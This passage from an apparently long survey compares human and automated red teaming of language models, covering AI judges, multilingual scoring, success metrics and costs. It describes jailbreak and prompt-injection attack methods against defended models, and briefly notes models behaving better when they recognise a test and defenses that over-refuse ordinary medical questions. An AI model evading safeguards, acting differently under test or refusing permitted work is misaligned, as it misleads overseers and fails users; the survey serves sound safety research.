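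In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test prompts for another. The first model took a description of the unwanted behavior, mainly offensive language, and generated a large set of prompts. A classifier then scored the target's replies. Some versions of the method generated prompts without feedback, while others used earlier results to guide later prompts. Most of this work dealt with single prompts, but they also explored conversations in which a model played the user.

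At Microsoft, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) developed the conversational approach further in *SAGE*. Their system needs people to provide a description of the application and a policy that defines the harm. One component writes opening requests that fit both. A language model then plays the user, with one of 32 personalities, and responds to the target for up to seven turns. Finally, GPT-4o judges the conversation against the policy.

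The researchers tested seven models as a general chatbot, a financial adviser and a medical adviser, with policies on sexual content, misinformation and violence. This produced 6,300 conversations. They report the share of conversations with at least one harmful turn and the share in which the model refused to engage. The refusal rate matters because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. The Llama 2 models had the lowest rates of harm but also refused often.

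Jindal and colleagues conclude that harm increases steadily with the length of the conversation. But a rate that counts any conversation with one harmful turn cannot fall as turns are added, so it cannot by itself show that models are more likely to respond harmfully later on. The result also depends on the attacker, since a low rate of harm may mean only that a weak attacker barely tested the target. Several candidates for the role repeated themselves, lost track of the conversation or refused to attack, and the researchers settled on a small model, Mistral 7B. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the seven models under test, the kind of conflict that MLCommons tries to avoid by combining judges.

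### Mistakes and hidden values

Derczynski and colleagues gave four reasons in 2023 for not leaving the scoring to software: automated systems make mistakes and apply values their creators have not made clear, work well in few languages, become outdated, and prevent assessors from learning. Language models have since replaced classifiers for much of this scoring, and recent studies have measured how well they do it.

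Results on the mistakes automated judges make depend on the type of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge the same replies. These answered 56 queries about violence, crime and self-harm, and 300 queries that sought advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or automated decisions about people. The judges agreed fairly closely on the safety of the replies about violence. For the other 300 queries, Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed with the other judges and labeled most replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice.

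The judges also classified the queries differently. Llama 3.3 classified 81% of the queries in the second group as safe, while Gemma 3 classified 13% as safe and put most of the rest in a middle category for requests with both good and bad uses. These differences support the objection about hidden values, because a team that picks a judge without a detailed policy also adopts that judge's standard of what is harmful. AILuminate's written rule on disclaimers at least makes the choice visible, so others can dispute it. However, the study used no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right.

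An automated judge can agree closely with people when it applies a specific policy. Jindal and colleagues report a kappa above 0.8 between their judge and three safety experts from their own company. But a judge trained on ordinary raters' labels may still miss the dangers those raters miss. MLCommons asked a psychiatry group at Stanford to label replies about suicide and self-harm because specialists may notice dangers that the average rater does not.

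### Languages other than English

The objection about languages is now weaker for widely spoken ones. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a language-model judge with native speakers who followed the same guidelines. Agreement on safe versus unsafe was 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) used a harder task with four labels, including "ambiguous". GPT-4o and 18 bilingual annotators reached an average kappa of 0.63 across languages on 3,000 replies, somewhat higher than the agreement among reviewers in Anthropic's exercise on a yes/no question. Giving partial credit for near misses raised the overall figure only from 0.64 to 0.67, so borderline cases may explain less of the disagreement than the paper suggests.

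Other figures need more caution. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that the majority vote of three judges matched human labels about 94% of the time, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies per language. When half the replies are harmful, false alarms have little effect on the total flagged as harmful, so the result does not carry over to a model that rarely produces harm. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports an average above 92% across ten languages, for models that also handle images. An average can hide a language in which the judge does badly.

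In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o labeled 94 of 311 Swahili replies "invalid", meaning neither safe nor unsafe, compared with none in English. It labeled 129 of the Swahili replies unsafe, which is 41% of all the replies but 59% of the valid ones, so excluding the invalid replies raises the unsafe rate by 18 percentage points. *When Safety Speaks a Language* used a judge instructed to count incoherent replies as safe, which can make a model look safer in the languages it writes worst.

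The same study compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's on 300 replies. People labeled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150, which the paper describes as closely consistent. Similar totals do not prove that both labeled the same replies unsafe, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Translation can also be used to test judges, since a reply should be as harmful in Hindi as in English. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated replies into five languages and had each judge label every version. On the safety of replies in regulated fields, one judge, Command-A, gave matching labels 98.7% of the time. Its Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09, because nearly all of its labels were the same and the rare exceptions, which a safety test is meant to find, did not fall on the same replies in each language. The translations came from Google Translate, so translation errors may explain some of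 the inconsistency.

The objection still applies to many other languages. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that neither language models nor automated judges yet cover many African languages well enough for their benchmark.

### Judges that age and assessors who stop learning

A classifier learns from text of a certain period and goes out of date as language changes. Derczynski and colleagues mention tools that treated any message with the word "toot" as profane, which became a problem when the social network Mastodon used it as the name for a post. When a judge runs on a company's servers, the company can change it without warning or withdraw it, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, and new scores can then no longer be compared with earlier ones. A team has to choose between a fixed judge that slowly goes out of date and a current one that may change between tests. *IndicSafe* and the study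 of Swahili replies still used GPT-4o, released in 2024, as the judge. None of these studies followed one judge over several years, so it is unknown how quickly a judge goes out of date.

The worry about learning is also plausible but unmeasured. Derczynski and colleagues argue that assessors improve by studying what a model produces, and that software will always deliver a score, even when the prompts are stale or unsuitable. AILuminate's scores can hide detail because it assigns each harmful reply to the hazard of the prompt. If a prompt about defamation leads to advice on committing a crime, the defamation grade gets worse and the crime grade stays the same, a mistake that a person reading the reply would notice.

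### Why practitioners use judges but trust people

The 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* build and use collections of harmful prompts. They rely on automated judges mainly because of scale. One had helped run a competition with more than two million interactions, too many for people to read. Others said that human evaluators are hard to recruit. Some look through a sample of replies themselves, then write judging instructions for a strong language model. One combined three automated scorers, hoping that their weaknesses would differ.

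Practitioners' complaints largely match the measurements. One found that a judge could give different scores to the same prompt. Another wanted teams to test a judge on their own task before relying on it, and noted that good judges are expensive. OpenAI banned a third practitioner's laboratory from its service because the research involved generating and evaluating harmful text, so a team that relies on a commercial service for its judge can lose access in the middle of a study.

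Most of the practitioners still considered human judgment more trustworthy. One said that people have "a level of precision that models lack". Yet only eight of the 22 described any human evaluation or inspection in their own work, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the people who did it. Their confidence in people therefore rests on experience rather than a comparison of error rates. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so teams at large developers, with more money and staff, may work differently.

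### How benchmarks age

The prompts go out of date as well. Developers learn which failures a public benchmark covers and fix those first. Copies of the prompts can also end up in later models' training data, even if nobody intends it. A model may then refuse the exact requests in the test but answer similar ones.

HarmBench relies on a rule to prevent this. Its 410 test behaviors are public, but developers of attacks and defenses may adjust their methods only on a separate set of 100. AILuminate relies mainly on secrecy. MLCommons drew its 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official prompts at random from the same pool, and it has published only a tenth of the practice set. A system that does much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones has probably been fitted to the practice prompts. MLCommons can also rotate reserve prompts into the official set. Because the official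 prompts are secret, outsiders cannot check them for errors. HarmBench is open, so one interviewee in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* could remove 100 of its copyright prompts because he disagreed with their labels.

A benchmark is saturated when most models score so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. Jindal and colleagues give the example of large Llama 3 models, which already scored above 95% on a well-known mathematics test. In a harm benchmark, saturation means failure rates close to zero, where a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real failures. AILuminate postpones saturation by grading against a reference that becomes stricter as the best small open models improve. A Good grade may therefore reflect different rates of harm in different years, so a buyer tracking a system over time should compare the percentages and check that the prompts and the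 judge have stayed the same. Even with new prompts, a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than it would with ordinary users.

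## What people and machines each find

Anthropic tested one safety measure in two ways and got different results. The measure was a prompt with 14 sample conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. In earlier tests with fixed prompts, it was surprisingly effective at making a model's text less toxic, especially for larger models. Ganguli and colleagues then had crowdworkers attack models given the 14 conversations and plain models given only one. The workers' ratings did not discernibly differ between the two. The scoring model's results also differed little, and at the largest size the plain model appeared less harmful.

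The researchers tentatively suggest that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a conversation with someone who wants the model to fail. The two approaches may also have picked up different harms, since the earlier tests measured toxic language while the crowdworkers could pursue anything they considered bad. Requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to draw out offensive language. Among the five most common topics, the success rate was relatively high for nonviolent unethical behavior, such as lying and cheating. A prompt that makes a model's language less toxic could leave those weaknesses in place. Moving from fixed prompts to crowdworkers changed who wrote the prompts, whether they could adapt and which harms were included, so it is unclear which change caused the discrepancy.

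### Three direct comparisons

Ganguli and colleagues left a comparison of human and automated red teaming to future work. Three other teams have since made that comparison, with conflicting results. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) compared professional red teamers at Scale AI with six automated attacks. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 400 days of records from their platform Crucible, where people try to make chatbots reveal secrets. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared the entrants in a competition with a search program that keeps rewriting its most promising attacks.

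| | Li and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attackers | Up to three experienced red teamers per goal | Users who typed their own attempts | Over 500 competitors, not all of whom tried every scenario |
| Automated attackers | Six published attack programs | Users who ran scripts, often alongside typing | One search program |
| Targets | Llama 3 8B with each of three defenses | Chatbots in 30 security challenges | AI agents in 29 scenarios, on models including Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 |
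| Effort | 30 minutes per person; default settings for software | Average of 8 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated one | No set limit for people; up to 800 attempts for the program |
| Judge | Human reviewers and GPT-4o | The platform, which checked for a secret code | The test software, with human judges for appeals |
| Success rate for people | 52% to 88% of 240 goals, depending on the defense | 47.6% of cases, each one user on one challenge | 100% of scenarios together; 75% for the best individual |
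| Success rate for software | 8% to 68% of goals, all six attacks combined | 69.5% of cases | 69% of scenarios |

Only Li and colleagues' comparison is about harmful text. Crucible's challenges are security puzzles, and the 29 scenarios test prompt injection through hidden instructions.

### Longer conversations in the 2024 study

The largest gap in Li and colleagues' results was on a defense called LAT, where people succeeded on 75.4% of goals and the automated attacks on 10.0%. The smallest was on DERTA, where people succeeded on 87.9% and the automated attacks on 68.3%. The comparison is uneven because the rules were very different. People could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successful attacks took more than one message, while every automated attack had to work in a single message. But two of the six automated programs could use the model's internal workings, which people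 could not see, and the automated total counted a goal if any of the six programs succeeded.

The judging was stricter for people. A human attack counted as a success only if both the reviewers and GPT-4o accepted it, and GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the attacks reviewers had approved. The human success rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Even so, Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior.

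The automated results also poorly predicted how the defenses would compare against human attackers. LAT and a third defense, RR, differed by less than two percentage points under automated attacks but by almost 24 points under human attack.

In a second experiment, human red teamers attacked a model from which researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. They beat the combined automated attacks by 25.6 percentage points on 43 questions, but they succeeded less often than against any of the other defenses, even with no time limit on each question. These red teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity, and Li and colleagues suspect that specialists would do better.

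### Automation on a puzzle platform

On Crucible, automated cases had a success rate about 22 percentage points higher than manual ones, but Mulla and colleagues counted a case as automated if the user ran a script at any stage. Of the 347 automated cases, 187 also included manual sessions. These mixed cases had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated ones. The 22-point gap compares people who used software with people who did not, so it is weak evidence about software that works alone.

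The researchers also had to infer who was using a script. They first labeled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual. They then sorted the rest with help from a trained classifier and two language models. Part of the difference in volume between the two groups therefore comes from these cutoffs.

Users chose their own method, which further complicates the comparison. Those who can write a script may be more skilled or determined than the average user, which would raise the automated success rate. But people also turn to scripts when a challenge is hard, which would lower it. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes and successful automated users 11.6 minutes, partly because few people would write a script for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

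Mulla and colleagues conclude that scripts are suited to systematic search and people to creative leaps. Their timings only partly support this, since users who worked manually were a median of 13 minutes faster on the challenges that called for systematic search.

### A crowd against one program

Nasr and colleagues report the most lopsided result, with people beating 100% of the scenarios and software beating 69%. But a scenario counted as beaten by people if any competitor beat it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. The search program had only one run per scenario. The researchers expect that it would do considerably better with several independent runs, because its results vary a lot between runs.

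Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them beat the program by about two scenarios, and the program beat the other two. This comparison is fairer but still not equal, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others. The competitors also did not know that a defense might be present. When the program attacked defenses that filter text, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score.

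The crowd's result still matters to a developer because many people will use a public product. But a team of two or three testers may not find what several hundred competitors found.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Nasr and colleagues also ran tests that help explain the discrepancy at Anthropic. They compared the search program with a fixed attack, a single template that comes with the benchmark. Against GPT-5 Mini without any added defense, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the search program succeeded in 75% of cases. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with a defense called MELON, the success rate was 0% for the fixed attack and 89% for the search program.

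No person wrote individual attacks in either test, so adaptation was enough to overturn a favorable result. In these experiments, going from a fixed attack to an adaptive one made a much larger difference than going from the program to the best individual. The crowdworkers in 2022 may have gotten a different result than the fixed prompts did mainly because they could adapt, and a good adaptive program might have matched the crowdworkers' result. However, a single template is a very weak fixed test, and a large benchmark would probably have found more.

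The results of the three comparisons differ largely because people and machines had different opportunities in each. Li and colleagues' programs could not hold a conversation, Crucible's scripts could make hundreds of attempts, and the competition pooled the successes of many people.

### What a success rate counts

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that red teaming has no standard definition of success. A report of "more success" may mean that a larger share of attempts worked, that more goals were achieved at least once, that the resulting harm was more serious, or that the testers found more distinct failures. A method can rank higher on one of these measures than on another.

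#### Success per attempt and per goal

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so many attempts can make up for a low success rate. A program that succeeds 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, while a person who succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance in five. The program therefore meets more goals, even though the person is 20 times as effective per attempt. On Crucible, 1.97% of attempts worked, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried.

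*IH-Challenge* (2026) covers tasks in which a model should follow its higher-priority instructions when other instructions conflict with them. In the study, 127 remote workers in the United States attacked GPT-5-Mini and a more robust version of it, refining their attacks as they went.

| | GPT-5-Mini | More robust version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 271 | 265 |
| Average attempts per task | 32.8 | 52.4 |
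| Success per attempt | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Success per task | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Success per task that the formula predicts | 39% | 19% |

The formula comes close for the first model but overestimates success for the second by more than rounding can explain. Attempts on the same task are not independent. Some tasks have a weakness that people can exploit repeatedly, while on others every attack fails, and a person who has run out of ideas may keep trying versions of an attack that has already failed.

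An average can hide this difference. Suppose attacks on one model have a 10% chance of success for every goal, while attacks on another always succeed for one goal in ten and never for the rest. With one attempt per goal, both models have an attack success rate of 10%. With 50 attempts per goal, where one success is enough, the rates are 99.5% and 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect with 100 harmful prompts. When they made a model's replies more random, the average success per attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest settings, but the distribution of success across prompts changed greatly.

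#### When the rules reward repetition

Success rates per attempt also depend on attackers' incentives. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, shorter successful entries earned more points, so people who had beaten a challenge kept sending new versions. Against one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of entries succeeded without a defense called Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it. Repeat entries from people who had already succeeded could explain the higher rate, and the defense itself probably did not help the attackers.

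For other challenges, the paper gives a success rate of 0.0% per entry but states that competitors beat every challenge. Both can be true if fewer than one entry in 2,000 worked, because the rate would round to 0.0%. Success per goal is the better measure of whether a determined attacker could get through, while the rate per attempt is more useful for estimating how much effort that would take.

#### Severity

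None of these rates measures how harmful the output was. Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to rate how harmful the replies were and how easily someone could act on them, but saw no clear pattern and did not report the ratings. Li and colleagues instead counted a reply as a success only if it answered every part of the harmful request. GPT-4o often accepted replies that answered only part of the request, or that were harmful but unrelated to it, so human reviewers checked every automated success it flagged. These checks make the count more accurate, but a reply that barely meets the standard still counts the same as one that could lead to someone's death.

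#### Distinct failures

A count of successes can also greatly overstate how much a team has learned. Competitors in Nasr and colleagues' study produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, but many of these may exploit the same weakness. To measure variety, a team first has to group successes that share a cause or meaning. It can then count the groups and check how evenly the successes are spread among them.

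Ecologists use a formula for this that also works for test results. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of successes in each group, the effective number of groups is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

If 100 successes are spread evenly over ten kinds of failure, the effective number of kinds is 10. If 91 are of one kind and the other nine kinds have one each, the effective number is 1.2, although the testers still found ten kinds. Both the effective number and the plain count are useful, since the rare kinds may include the most serious harm.

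Coverage is the share of listed harms for which the testers succeeded at least once, or at least made a serious attempt. A test can reach full coverage and still miss every harm that its designers left off the list.

### Whether people find harms in finer detail

The three direct comparisons do not test Derczynski and colleagues' claim that human-led work shows harms in finer detail. In each, the attackers pursued goals chosen in advance, so neither people nor software could get credit for discovering a harm not on the list. The comparisons mainly measure how often attackers got past a model's safeguards, not how harms affect particular groups. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most studies of such attacks treat safety as refusing harmful prompts.

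Li and colleagues come closest to testing whether people have an advantage where harm depends on social context, because they break their results down by type of harm. Some types, such as harassment and bullying, were harder for the automated attacks than for people, which is consistent with such an advantage. But the harassment and bullying category has only 21 goals, and the breakdown does not show whom the abuse targeted or in what setting.

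#### What testers notice beyond the score

Li and colleagues also invited their red teamers to comment on the defenses. One reported that the model with the RR defense could break down into gibberish when a user asked an innocent medical question, such as what doctors do. Another said they would look for an alternative because the defended models were so restrictive. The red teamers thus found that the defense itself could harm ordinary users with health questions, although nobody had set finding such harms as a goal. Their comments are a small example of the finer detail Derczynski and colleagues have in mind, but the survey was optional and does not show how common the problem was.

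Automated tests can measure a similar problem once somebody decides to look for it. When Nasr and colleagues added a filter called Protect AI to an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent's score for completing ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 39%. The red teamer's comment gives some idea of who would notice such a loss and when, which the automated test does not measure. The two findings concern different defenses, so they cannot show which method would have found more on the same system.

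Some of the detail in human-led work may come from reading replies rather than writing prompts. Anthropic's crowdworkers made 916 attempts to obtain personal information. When the researchers read some of the results, they found addresses that appeared to be neither real nor accurate, and an invented address does not leak anyone's private data. Similarly, in the STAR exercise, members of a targeted group judged hate speech differently from outsiders but were no better at provoking it. If this holds more widely, a team could let software write many of the prompts and still get much of the detail from human readers.

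#### Variety in human and automated findings

The evidence on variety is mostly informal, and neither of the following observations compares people with software. Nasr and colleagues looked over their search program's attacks and saw many different approaches but, "at a glance", no completely new strategy. They do not report a similar analysis of the competitors' entries. Ganguli and colleagues thought their crowdworkers' attacks were more varied than those in an earlier human-written data set, but they had not measured this, and they attributed the difference at least partly to having collected more data.

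Software can find at least some harms to particular groups. According to Ganguli and colleagues, the automated method of Perez and colleagues found groups of people whom a chatbot discussed offensively, as well as leaks of personal information and private training data. The crowdworkers uncovered similar harms. The automated method did, however, start from human-written attacks.

The crowdworkers' data also contains small clusters of attacks on less obvious subjects, such as animal abuse and subtle misinformation. An automated attacker could look for these too, if its instructions allowed it. Feffer and colleagues argue that which harms an exercise covers is a design decision, because its instructions limit what the attackers look for. This inference is reasonable, but their experiment measured success rates, not the range of harms found. They varied how precisely the instructions named a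 harm, which is different from how precisely a finding describes one.

In Feffer and colleagues' review, instructions for human testers range from an open-ended request to make the AI behave badly to a request to test for a single named risk. If a study gives people open-ended instructions and gives the software a list of goals, the people will probably report a wider range of harms even if they are no better at finding them.

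A direct test of the claim would give human red teamers and automated systems the same open brief, the same model and an equal budget. Readers who did not know the source of each finding would label the harm, the setting and the people affected, and count the distinct findings. The same readers would also have to examine the machine-generated attacks that an automated judge had rated harmless, to separate the value of human prompts from the value of human reading.

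### How far older results apply in 2026

Automated attackers improved quickly after the 2024 study. Against RR, the defense that held up best in that study, the six programs together succeeded on 8.3% of goals, while people succeeded on 51.7%. A year later, Nasr and colleagues reported a 100% success rate for a different automated method against Circuit Breakers, a defense from the same research paper as RR. Both teams used goals from HarmBench.

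The later attacker was a language model that learned from its results. It had 32 sessions of five attempts for each goal, and its score used probabilities inside the target model, which an ordinary user cannot see. The researchers checked the successes by hand, because such an attacker can learn to raise its score without achieving the goal. The two set-ups are too different to show exactly how much automation had improved. They do show that software's poor result in 2024 reflected those six programs and their limits, and is weak evidence about automated attacks in general.

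Targets have also become harder to attack, at least with simple methods. When Feffer and colleagues sent unrefined machine-written prompts to their five target models, the attacks failed, so they added PAIR, a program that revises each prompt based on the results. PAIR was also one of the six in the 2024 study. Human attackers need persistence too. *IH-Challenge* reports a success rate of 1.5% per attempt against GPT-5-Mini, while Anthropic's crowdworkers reported success in about 35% of their attempts in 2022. The tasks and definitions of success differ, but a team that planned its testing hours around the older rate could stop far too early.

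These two studies from 2026 do not show whether people or software are now better at attacking models, because one had only human attackers and the other only automated ones. The search program that came close to the best individual in 2025 used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks. With a stronger model, the program might overtake that person, but its targets would also be stronger, so the percentages from the older comparisons are a poor basis for choosing a method in 2026. The effect of repeated attempts and the weakness of fixed attacks depend less on particular models and are more likely to hold. A developer can compare people and software on its own system by giving a few testers and an adaptive program the same goals and recording the attempts and distinct failures for each.

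## What each method costs, and who can afford it

Every additional conversation in human-led testing takes someone's time. An automated test costs little to repeat, but a team has to first build it and check its judge. Which method is cheaper depends on how many tests the team runs and what it counts as a result.

### What a team pays for

| | Human-led testing | Automated testing |
|---|---|---|
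| Before the first test | Planning, recruitment, training, software to record conversations | Planning, prompts, engineering, checks of the judge against human labels |
| For each test | Assessors' hours, second readings, expert fees, wellbeing support | Use of the tested model, the attacking model and the judge |
| To keep it going | Replacements for assessors who leave, new briefings | New prompts, judge updates, software maintenance |

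Ofcom reports that no company publishes the full cost of a red-teaming exercise. Most published prices cover only one or two cost items.

### The price of people's time

Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of Anthropic's crowdworkers at no less than $60,000, or about $1.54 for each of the 38,961 attacks. This fits the pay rates on Mechanical Turk, where workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. Engineers' time, model training and computing raised the total to at least $600,000, or about $15 per attack. A company that tests a finished model may pay less, because Anthropic's total includes training the models that the workers attacked.

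Having reviewers read the transcripts can cost more than the attacks. Anthropic paid its reviewers at least $20 an hour, and three of them read each sampled transcript. The paper gives no reading time, but if each reading took three minutes, three would cost $3, about twice what a worker earned for the attack. Longer conversations also cost more. Participants in Google DeepMind's STAR exercise spent 3,236 hours attacking and judging. At $20 an hour, their time would cost about $65,000, or $7.74 per conversation.

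Experts charge more than other red teamers. According to Ofcom, OpenAI invited 50 specialists to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each before its release in 2023, and apparently paid them about $100 an hour. At that rate, their time alone would have cost $50,000 to $200,000.

Expert-written test sets are expensive partly because other experts have to review them. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 realistic work tasks, cost about $566,000 to produce. The estimate assumes that each task had five reviews of 109 minutes, which comes to about nine hours and $429 per task. The paper has low to medium confidence in this figure and considers it probably a lower bound. It puts the cost of its own machine-written set, with at least 2,150 tasks, at under $1,000. That figure covers only generation, whereas the GDPval estimate includes validation,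 so the comparison favors the machine-written set. The paper acknowledges that GDPval may still be the better test because of the quality of its data. Neither set tests for harm, but a benchmark of medical or legal harms would need similar expert review.

### Ofcom's case study

Ofcom gives the most detailed public breakdown of the labor in a single exercise, although the exercise is fictional. In it, a large social media service used mostly by children wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and first checks whether the chatbot will generate content about eating disorders. The team has 12 members, including an AI specialist and a specialist in the harm.

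| Stage | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team, setting objectives and writing scenarios | 43 |
| Running the tests | 55 |
| Analyzing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |
| Total | 143 |

People write the first prompts, a language model produces variations until there are 10,000, and classifiers label the replies. Even with this automation, the exercise takes about two-thirds of one person's working year. More than 60% of that time is spent on planning, analysis and reporting, so faster testing software would leave most of the work unchanged.

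Ofcom doesn't give a cost in money. At an invented rate of $500 per person-day, the labor would cost $71,500, or about $7 per prompt. The estimate leaves out the cost of fixing the chatbot, and it leaves out computing because Ofcom expects most services to use machines they already have. The exercise would need at least four A100 graphics processors, and Ofcom accepts that small companies and independent testers may have to pay extra for them.

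All this effort covers one type of harm. Ofcom expects later exercises to cost less as the team gains experience, including when it tests the same chatbot for other harms. Testing video and audio would cost more because people take longer to review them.

### The price of automated tests

Conversations between models can be very cheap. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests whether models give in to a user who argues with them. Testing 13 models, with 228 five-turn conversations each, cost an estimated $341, or about 12 cents per conversation. The model that played the user accounted for 67% of the cost and the judge for 4%.

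*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents, which are models that write and run programs, for harmful behavior. Building it cost $1,224 in model use, with 70% spent on the tested agents, 26% on the model that proposed the test cases and 4% on the judge. In both projects, a cheaper judge would have saved almost nothing. Tripling the spending on the judge in the opinion test would have added only about 8% to the bill. Since judge errors can distort a score more than sampling does, a better judge may be one of the cheapest improvements, provided the team checks that the more expensive model is more accurate.

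The cost of running a benchmark can depend heavily on which model is tested. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that one test of scientific knowledge cost $81 on GPT-4.5 and $1.09 on DeepSeek-R1 at April 2025 prices. A run of *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which tests how models use software tools, cost $3 on Claude Haiku 5.5. The same volume of text would cost an estimated $54 on Sonnet 5.5 and $193 on Fable 5.1.

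Long conversations are expensive because the software sends the earlier text again at every step. If each turn adds *L* tokens, a model reads about

*L* × (1 + 2 + … + *T*) = *L* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2

tokens over *T* turns. A seven-turn conversation therefore involves reading 28 times as much text as a single turn, although providers may charge less for text they have recently processed.

Published totals can also be wrong. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that help with everyday tasks, reports a cost of about $1,500 for testing seven models on roughly 1,000 tasks each, but its token counts and prices imply about $2,430. Even the higher figure is only about 35 cents per task, but a team with a fixed budget of $1,500 could run out of money before finishing.

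Repeating tests multiplies these costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison of nine models on nine agent benchmarks, which took 21,730 runs and cost about $40,000. Running each test eight times to see how much the results vary would cost about $320,000. These benchmarks measure ability rather than harm.

Some teams save money by using fewer questions. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computing for one large fixed benchmark by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, they cut it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Tests for rare harms can save less this way, because a small sample may rank the models correctly and still miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies.

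### When automation becomes cheaper

Let *F* be the setup cost, *v* the cost per test and *n* the number of tests. The total cost is *F* + *v* × *n*. With *a* for automated and *m* for manual testing, the two totals are equal when

*n* = (*F*ₐ − *F*ₘ) / (*v*ₘ − *v*ₐ).

In an invented example, automated testing costs $30,000 to set up and $0.05 per test, while manual testing costs $5,000 to set up and $15 per test. The total costs are equal at about 1,670 tests ($25,000 / $14.95). For 500 tests, manual testing costs $12,500 and automated testing costs $30,025. For 10,000 tests, manual testing costs $155,000 and automated testing costs $30,500.

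The break-even point is sensitive to the assumptions. It rises to about 16,800 tests if a manual test costs $1.54, the pay per attack in Anthropic's exercise. It falls to about 330 if a manual test costs the original $15 but free software reduces the gap in setup costs from $25,000 to $5,000. Adding human checks of the judge's work has less effect. If the judge flags 7% of replies and a person checks each flagged reply for $3, the cost per automated test rises by 21 cents and the break-even point moves only to about 1,700.

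A developer that tests every new version of a model reaches the break-even point sooner, because it pays for the software once but for people's time with each version. If the old prompts and judge don't suit a new product, however, the developer has to pay much of the setup cost again.

### Cost per distinct confirmed failure

The break-even formula treats every test as equally valuable. But a team that wants to fix a model needs failures that are real and different from those it already knows about. A better unit for this purpose is

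cost per distinct confirmed failure = total cost / number of distinct failures that people have confirmed.

Suppose each method in the example runs 1,670 tests and costs about $30,000. If people find 60 distinct confirmed failures and software finds 20, each failure costs $500 to find with people and $1,500 with software. Increasing the software run to 10,000 tests would add only about $400, and the software would match the human cost per failure if it found 61 distinct failures in total. Whether it could find that many depends on how often the extra tests repeat known failures, which can't be determined from the price per test.

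In real projects, the two units can give very different costs. *VeriHarm-Bench* cost $1.17 for each of the 1,046 candidate cases that its judge scored, or $8.16 for each of the 150 that made it into the finished benchmark. In Anthropic's exercise, $15 per attack becomes about $44 per success if 35% of attacks succeeded, as the crowdworkers reported. Each distinct success cost even more, because some workers sent many near-copies of the same attack.

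The price of one successful run can understate the cost of a search for software bugs. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) examines Anthropic's claims about its model Mythos Preview. The run that found one widely publicized bug cost under $50, but nobody could know beforehand which run would succeed. The whole search took 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833 on average. The cost of a usable finding is unknown because Anthropic did not publish the number of duplicates or the hours people spent checking the results.

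*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses a similar measure with time in place of money, counting unique validated failures per unit of time. Experts check a sample for false alarms. The paper also measures severity and whether each failure can be reproduced. Severity is worth reporting alongside the money or time spent, since ten mild insults may matter less than one convincing set of dangerous medical instructions.

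Cost per failure is a poor guide when measuring a failure rate. It rises as a model becomes safer, and a team that finds no failures cannot calculate it. At the invented prices above, the 1,000 failure-free tests needed to support a failure rate below 0.3% would cost $50 with software and $15,000 with people, excluding setup.

### What a small team can afford

A small team can afford to send many text prompts to current models. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which had no funding, tested six models on a guessing game for $363. The paper notes that this is less than a researcher's daily rate, but the total excludes the researcher's own time and about $47 spent on a run discarded because of an engineering error.

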